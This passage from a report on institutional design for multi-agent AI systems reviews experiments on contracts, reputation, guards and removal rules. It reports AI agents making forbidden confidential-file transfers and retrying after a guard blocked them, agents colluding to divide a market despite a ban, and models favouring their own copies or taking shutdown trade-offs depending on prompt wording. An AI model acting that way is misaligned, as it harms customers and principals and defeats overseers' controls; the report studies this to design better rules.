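*Contracts* add payments between players. If a defector must pay the other player 2 points, defecting against a cooperator yields only 1 point, and cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other player does.

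Tewolde and colleagues prove that each arrangement can support any outcome that all players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. Repetition and reputation require a high enough chance of further rounds, and reputation also requires detailed records. The theorem shows that cooperation can be stable, but universal defection remains an equilibrium too, so the experiment tested which outcome the models would reach. In the table, a score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

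| Arrangement | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a calculation in which models that earned more points became more common. Without any arrangement, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated fairly often. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured cooperation. This matters for a designer who hopes to rely on kind agents, because principals will tend to abandon those agents if the rules let others exploit them. However, the calculation only reweighted six existing models and did not test agents trained to defeat the rules.

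Contracts may have done well because they state plainly how an action changes the payoff, whereas a reputation system leaves each agent to interpret its partners' histories. Tewolde cautions that the ranking applies to the versions tested. A reputation system with an agreed norm for judging past behaviour might score higher.

CoopEval is consistent with Huang and colleagues' theorem because its contracts could refer to every action a player took. Contracts in the hidden-effort games could not, and selfish agents under an enforced contract often failed to reach the best outcome. A designer should therefore first try to make the important actions or results verifiable, and rely on agents' values for what remains hidden.

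### How stable are the values of newer models?

Some newer models do show concern for others without being instructed to. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) studied GPT Sol 5.6, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in a simulated economy. Agents earned credits by completing tasks, paid 10 credits a round for upkeep, and shut down if their balance fell below zero. Each agent chose between packages that set the tasks and pay for both itself and another agent.

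The researchers varied whether future partners would learn of an agent's choices, to separate concern for others from self-interest. GPT Sol and GLM became more generous when future partners would find out, so part of their generosity was meant to build a reputation. Fable generally valued other agents' credits as highly as its own, and it made little difference whether future partners would find out.

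These dispositions changed with the wording of the prompt. GPT Sol often accepted shutdown to give 10,000 credits to an agent described as its "continuation", but almost never did so for a "fork", though both terms referred to an exact copy of its context. When the prompt described a repeated evaluation scored on average credits, GPT Sol and GLM became less cooperative, and Fable began to favour copies of itself. Perrault and Wilder warn that results from one such environment may not predict behaviour in another.

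Concern for other agents can also conflict with an agent's duty to its principal. A firm that pays for an agent may not want it to give up 10 credits so that a stranger's agent can gain 10. If agents favour their own copies and competing firms rent the same model, the firms' agents might cooperate at the customers' expense.

### Whose welfare the agents consider

The formula for the prosocial weight does not specify whose gains count towards the total. In the earlier example of two firms that could divide a market, agents that maximise the firms' combined gains will divide it, and a higher prosocial weight makes them less likely to break the agreement. If the total also includes customers' gains, competing produces a slightly higher total, but the agents need enough information to estimate the effect on customers.

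Huang and colleagues acknowledge that maximising a total can produce unfair results, and they designed their experiments so that the highest total was also the fairest outcome. When the two differ, a prosocial agent that maximises the total may sacrifice one principal's interests to give the others slightly more, so it can't replace a guaranteed minimum for each principal.

Agents with better values would still need rules, even if everyone agreed on those values. Trivedi and colleagues argue that an AI system can match its specification perfectly, including the values in it, and still make things worse once others adapt to it. They imagine booking agents that make spare restaurant reservations to serve their users well. Restaurants overbook in response, and some tables stay empty while some people cannot get one. An agent that cared about all diners might hold fewer spare bookings, but it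 could not know how many the other agents held. A booking system that allowed each diner only one reservation per evening would solve that problem directly.

Where effort cannot be verified, a marketplace might admit only agents that have passed a test of their prosocial weight. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect one another's code or instructions before they cooperate. Inspection would itself require an institution, because principals would have to disclose instructions they might prefer to keep secret, and someone would have to confirm that the inspected agent was the one running. The marketplace would also need to repeat the test whenever a principal changed an agent's instructions, because replacing a single word changed GPT Sol's choices.

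## Testing a rule system

If violations fall after a marketplace introduces a rule, the rule may not be the reason. Principals may have switched to better models in the same week, or trade may have been slow. To find out what a rule does, a designer has to try it and its alternatives on the same agents doing the same tasks.

### Changing only the rules

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) describes the basic procedure. The tester changes only the part of the instructions that states the rule, and keeps the agents, their goals, the starting conditions and what each agent can observe the same. Any difference in the results then comes from the rule or from chance.

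Chance differences between runs can be very large. In an early test of their simulated town, Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran five pairs of runs to compare penalties that depended on witnesses with penalties that depended on a signed record. There were 21, 68, 46, 67 and 65 offences in the witness runs, and 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2 in the corresponding signed-record runs. Someone who ran only the first pair would conclude that signed records greatly increase offences, and someone who ran only the last would conclude that they almost eliminate them. Over all five pairs, the totals were nearly equal, at 267 offences with witnesses and 260 with signed records.

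Testers should repeat every comparison. They should also write down their measures and pass marks before the first run, because otherwise they can pick whichever measure happened to come out well. People testing a system they built are especially tempted to do this.

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Attempted violations | How often agents try something forbidden |
| Realised violations | How often the forbidden action takes effect |
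| Work completed | How many tasks agents finish without a violation |
| Total benefit | The gains and losses of everyone affected, including outsiders |
| Worst-off party | The smallest gain, or largest loss, of any party |
| Wrongful blocks and penalties | How often the system stops or punishes permitted conduct |
| Cost | Computing, staff time and delay |

A combined score can misrepresent how well a rule works. Hyland-Wood and colleagues called a town stable if at least half its agents survived, the agents passed a vote on the final day, and offences stayed within a limit. In one set of three runs, the system blocked every offence, but one town still failed because most of its agents ran out of energy and died. The combined score would have counted this failure against the rule, even though the rule had worked as intended.

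An indicator can improve while the system gets worse. Marsden and colleagues simulated a tribunal that investigated sabotage in a mine, and gradually removed information about how warning signs had changed overnight. Wrongful accusations rose from 4 to 39, while the total number of verdicts stayed at 102. Results on a routine check of whether verdicts had sufficient grounds improved. The researchers could see the errors only because the simulation recorded who the real saboteurs were.

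### The POLIS delegation experiment

Abdullah X used this kind of test to study the rule that an agent at Alpha may not send the confidential file to Beta without approval. The agent could take up to six actions. Work from Beta's specialist was worth 10 points, or 9 if the agent obtained approval first. Work from Alpha's own specialist was worth 10, 8, 5 or 2 points, depending on the case. As this value fell, obeying the rule without asking for approval became less attractive.

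The 96 cases combined these four payoffs with six kinds of work, such as law and procurement, and four situations. In one situation, the file could go to Beta after an authorised removal of sensitive details, so a guard that stopped every transfer would have blocked some permitted ones. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2) each handled every case under six rule regimes, for a total of 2,304 runs. An ordinary program decided whether each transfer broke the rule.

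| Regime | Runs with a forbidden transfer | Tasks completed without one | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 12.0% | 86.5% | 7.51 |
| Short written rule | 7.0% | 90.9% | 7.37 |
| Detailed written rule | 0% | 95.1% | 6.24 |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 1.8% | 93.5% | 6.76 |
| Guard that checks a changeable record | 5.7% | 93.2% | 7.08 |
| Guard that checks the original permission | 0% | 95.6% | 6.78 |

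Without rules, agents made no forbidden transfers when Alpha's specialist was worth 10 points, but they made at least one in 20.8% of runs when it was worth only 2. A guard that relied on a changeable record did worse than one that checked the original permission.

The last column shows why a designer should not look at benefit alone. It includes small deductions for delays and blocked actions but none for leaked files, so having no rules scores best. If each leak deducted *L* points, having no rules would be best for *L* below about 3, the short written rule between about 3 and 8, and the guard that checks the original permission above about 8. A designer who allows no leaks would choose that guard without having to estimate *L*.

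The detailed written rule also prevented every leak, but its average value was 8% lower than that guard's, possibly because of how the rule was worded. It required agents to use a compliant internal route if one was available, so an agent that followed it literally would accept 2 points from Alpha's specialist instead of asking for approval and getting 9.

### What a count of zero can hide

The detailed rule and the better guard had the same number of violations, but for different reasons. Under the detailed rule, no agent attempted a forbidden transfer. Under the guard, agents attempted forbidden transfers in 51 of 384 runs, slightly more often than with no rules, and the guard stopped them all. An agent kept control after a refusal and could try something else, so an attempt carried little risk. The agent went on to finish the task safely in 44 of the 51 runs and never finished in the other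 seven.

The two systems would therefore fail in different circumstances. If the guard broke down, many of those attempts would become leaks. If a principal switched to a less obedient model, the written rule might fail while the guard still worked. A designer could use both, but none of the six regimes did.

Zero violations in 384 runs also does not mean the true rate is zero. If each run had a 0.5% chance of a violation, a tester would still see no violations in 384 runs about 15% of the time. At 1%, that falls to about 2%. Abdullah X calculates an upper bound of 0.99%. At that rate, a marketplace with 100,000 similar transfers a month would have nearly 1,000 leaks a month.

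Even that bound applies only to cases like the ones tested. In a separate set of runs, Abdullah X described the same tasks in three equivalent ways. Violations occurred in 1.7% of the runs under the detailed rule and in none under the guard that checked the original permission.

More runs would help establish how reliable the written rule is, but testers would learn less from them about the guard, because a program that checks every transfer against the original permission will pass any number of ordinary cases. Testers can learn more about a guard by looking for ways around it or feeding it the violations it is meant to stop. Marsden and colleagues recorded 2,581 claims of finished work from language-model inhabitants of their settlement. None was false, so, as they acknowledge, the check against false claims never had anything to reject.

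These runs were among 5,280 in Abdullah X's wider study, which used about $3 of model time in total, so designers of simple systems have little reason to use small samples. But only one agent made decisions in each delegation run, so the experiment cannot reveal harm that several agents cause together. Testing for that harm requires longer and more expensive simulations.

### Why a written rule worked here but not in the market

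The detailed rule worked, but a written ban on collusion had little effect overall in the market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. Three differences between the experiments may explain why the results differed.

The agents had different incentives. An agent with a confidential file would lose only 1 point by getting approval instead of breaking the rule. A firm in the market had no lawful option nearly as profitable as dividing the market. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit and to settle on a strategy once it was confident that nothing would earn more. Even the notice that banned collusion included an instruction for firms to choose the quantities that maximised their own profit.

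The *horizon* differed too. The file agent made at most six decisions about one task, while the firms played many rounds, saw up to 30 earlier ones and kept notes on what had worked. This gave them time to discover that specialising was profitable. They could also have learned that nothing happened to firms that ignored the notice warning that someone might be monitoring them.

The rules also differed in *clarity*. The file rule listed tempting excuses, such as translating or relabelling the file, stated that none of them removed the restriction, and specified what the agent should do instead. The market notice banned specialising in some products while leaving others to competitors, but did not specify how much specialisation was too much. A firm that can make one product more cheaply has a legitimate reason to make more of it, and whether the market is divided also depends on its rival's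 choices.

These explanations are inferences, because the two experiments used different models and tasks. The best evidence is for clarity, since the violation rate was 7% under the short rule about the file and zero under the detailed one. But detail does not always help, as there were seven violations after the file's original permission was added to the detailed rule. The choice of model also matters. On a collusion scale from 0 to 4, the written ban lowered the average from 3.2 to 2.4 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents but raised it from 2.9 to 3.6 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents.

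Researchers could test the explanations by changing one feature at a time. They could remove the approval option from the file task, give the firms a numerical limit on specialisation, or change how the rule is presented. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) cites a study of daycare centres where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, because they saw the fine as a price for extra time. An agent told that a violation "costs 5 points" might likewise think it may break the rule if it gives up the points.

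### Separating rules from capability

Adding rules often means adding computation as well. A system with reviewers and votes calls the model more often than a single agent does, so it may perform better simply because it does more work. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, uses three controls to separate these effects:

- the same model without the rules, called the same number of times
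- a larger model without the rules
- the same procedure with a deliberately broken rule.

The broken rule shows whether the procedure works for the reason its designer gives. Suppose a rule sends each question to an agent with a certificate in that subject. If accuracy rises by 30 points when the certificates are genuine and by 25 when they are random, only 5 points come from matching questions to expertise. (These numbers are invented.)

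In one of Han's puzzles, agents had to combine 16 clues to choose the right answer from 12 options. Under the rules, four agents running an 8-billion-parameter model copied out four clues each. The system checked each copy against the original and pooled the results, and a fifth call to the model gave the answer. This was 58 percentage points more accurate than five calls to a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy depended heavily on how the rules distributed the clues, falling from 100% to 26% when three agents received only two clues each.

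Another test, closer to the problem of enforcement, is Han's simulation of agents that could gain by filing false reports. Auditing 10% of the reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%, while giving the agents better private information instead raised it only to about 40%. But when an auditor could not tell a false report from a true one, penalties had no effect at any of the four levels tested. The reporters in this simulation were simple programs. In a trial with language models, the models reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so it remains unclear how they would respond to audits if they had a strong reason to lie.

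More capable models sometimes made the rules unnecessary. Across three kinds of task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained no more from working rules than from broken ones, while DeepSeek V3.2 gained a great deal and Gemini 2.5 Pro was in between. Each comparison had only ten pairs of cases. Still, designers should retest rules that help agents share or organise information, because newer models may be able to do this without them. Greater capability is less likely to replace rules that settle conflicts of interest, because an agent that reasons better may just become better at getting what its principal wants.

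### Rules about who bears a loss

Chen's own experiment varied the rule for what happens when a group fails. Three agents had 12 units of resources between them and up to three rounds to contribute enough to reach a target. After a failed round, the rule could remove one agent from the game. Removal represented consequences such as a shutdown or reduced access. If the group was still short at the end, all remaining agents were removed. Each agent's goal was to survive and become the richest.

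Chen tested five rules on seven models in 228 settings, for a total of 33,924 games. The table shows the average share of agents removed for four of the models.

| Who is removed after a failed round | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the end | 41% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| An agent chosen at random | 16% | 40% | 13% | 21% |
| An agent chosen by vote | 18% | 76% | 13% | 47% |
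| The poorest agent | 48% | 71% | 16% | 46% |
| The richest agent | 9% | 37% | 29% | 58% |

No rule was safest for every model. Removing the richest agent worked best for Gemini 3 Pro and worst for Claude Haiku 4.5. Waiting until the end was safest for six of the seven models, but Gemini 3 Pro lost 41% of its agents under that rule. A designer who tested only Claude Haiku 4.5 could easily have chosen a rule that fails badly when principals use another model.

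Removing the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule for any model in any setting. Suppose the agents have 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10. The two richer agents could reach the target without the poorest one. But if nobody contributes in the first round, the rule removes the poorest agent, so the other two are safe for the moment and keep all their resources. Under this rule, an agent with the fewest resources was removed in 30% to 87% of games, depending on the model.

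Chen then used GPT-5.1 in 17 of the settings to test whether the wording of the rule encouraged this. In a one-round version, an agent with the fewest resources was removed in 81% of games when the rule specified that the poorest would go, and in 22% when the rule had the same effect but did not specify who would go. Hiding the target helped less in three-round games, where the second figure rose to 65% because agents could work out the target from the first removal. Secrecy would also be unfair to principals, who need to know what could happen to their agents before they join.

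Chen recommends that designers set limits on group failure and exploitation, test each rule with the models and resources the system will have, and reject any rule that exceeds a limit. Designers should repeat the test whenever the model, instructions, resources or rule changes. In an open society, principals change models without asking, so the designer can't test every combination. One option is to compare each rule's worst result across many models. By that standard, random removal (40%) is about as good as waiting until the end (41%), but on average across the seven models, waiting removes about 9% of agents and random removal about 19%. The choice depends on how much the designer knows about which models principals will use.

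### Values that tests rarely measure

Most of these tests measure violations, completed work and total gains. Some also measure equality or the poorest agent's outcome. The tests seldom measure other moral values, so a designer who prioritizes those values often has no evidence about whether a rule satisfies them. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* proposes testing whole institutions and draws attention to whether sanctions are understandable, legitimate, proportional and reversible.

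Designers could measure several neglected values with records that a simulation can easily keep.

| Value | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Privacy | How much the enforcers and other agents learn about a principal beyond what they need |
| Fair hearing | The share of penalised principals who could respond first, and how many penalties an appeal reverses |
| Liberty | The share of harmless plans that the rules forbid |
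| Equal treatment | The difference in wrongful blocks between groups of principals |

A test can involve a value such as privacy without measuring it. The POLIS experiment counted forbidden transfers of a confidential file but not how much each transfer revealed, so a leaked summary counted the same as the whole document. *House Rules* presents an open-source simulation that could support better tests of privacy. It includes a market for code and a poker tournament, and researchers can change which agents' identities are visible and whether others can review a trade. They could then measure how much trust agents lose when the rules protect their identities.

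Some of these measures need a reliable judge. Ye and Steinhardt used a small language model to decide which agents had broken the norms, and it agreed with a more expensive judge about 81% to 89% of the time. Deciding whether a post is deceptive takes interpretation, and deciding whether a penalty is proportionate is harder. Human reviewers, including some people whom the judgements would disadvantage, should check a sample of them.

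Legitimacy is the hardest of these values to simulate. An agent can report that it accepts a rule, but its principal may never have seen the rule, or may object only after losing a dispute. To measure legitimacy, a designer would have to ask the principals, and also people with no agent in the system, such as customers and neighbours.
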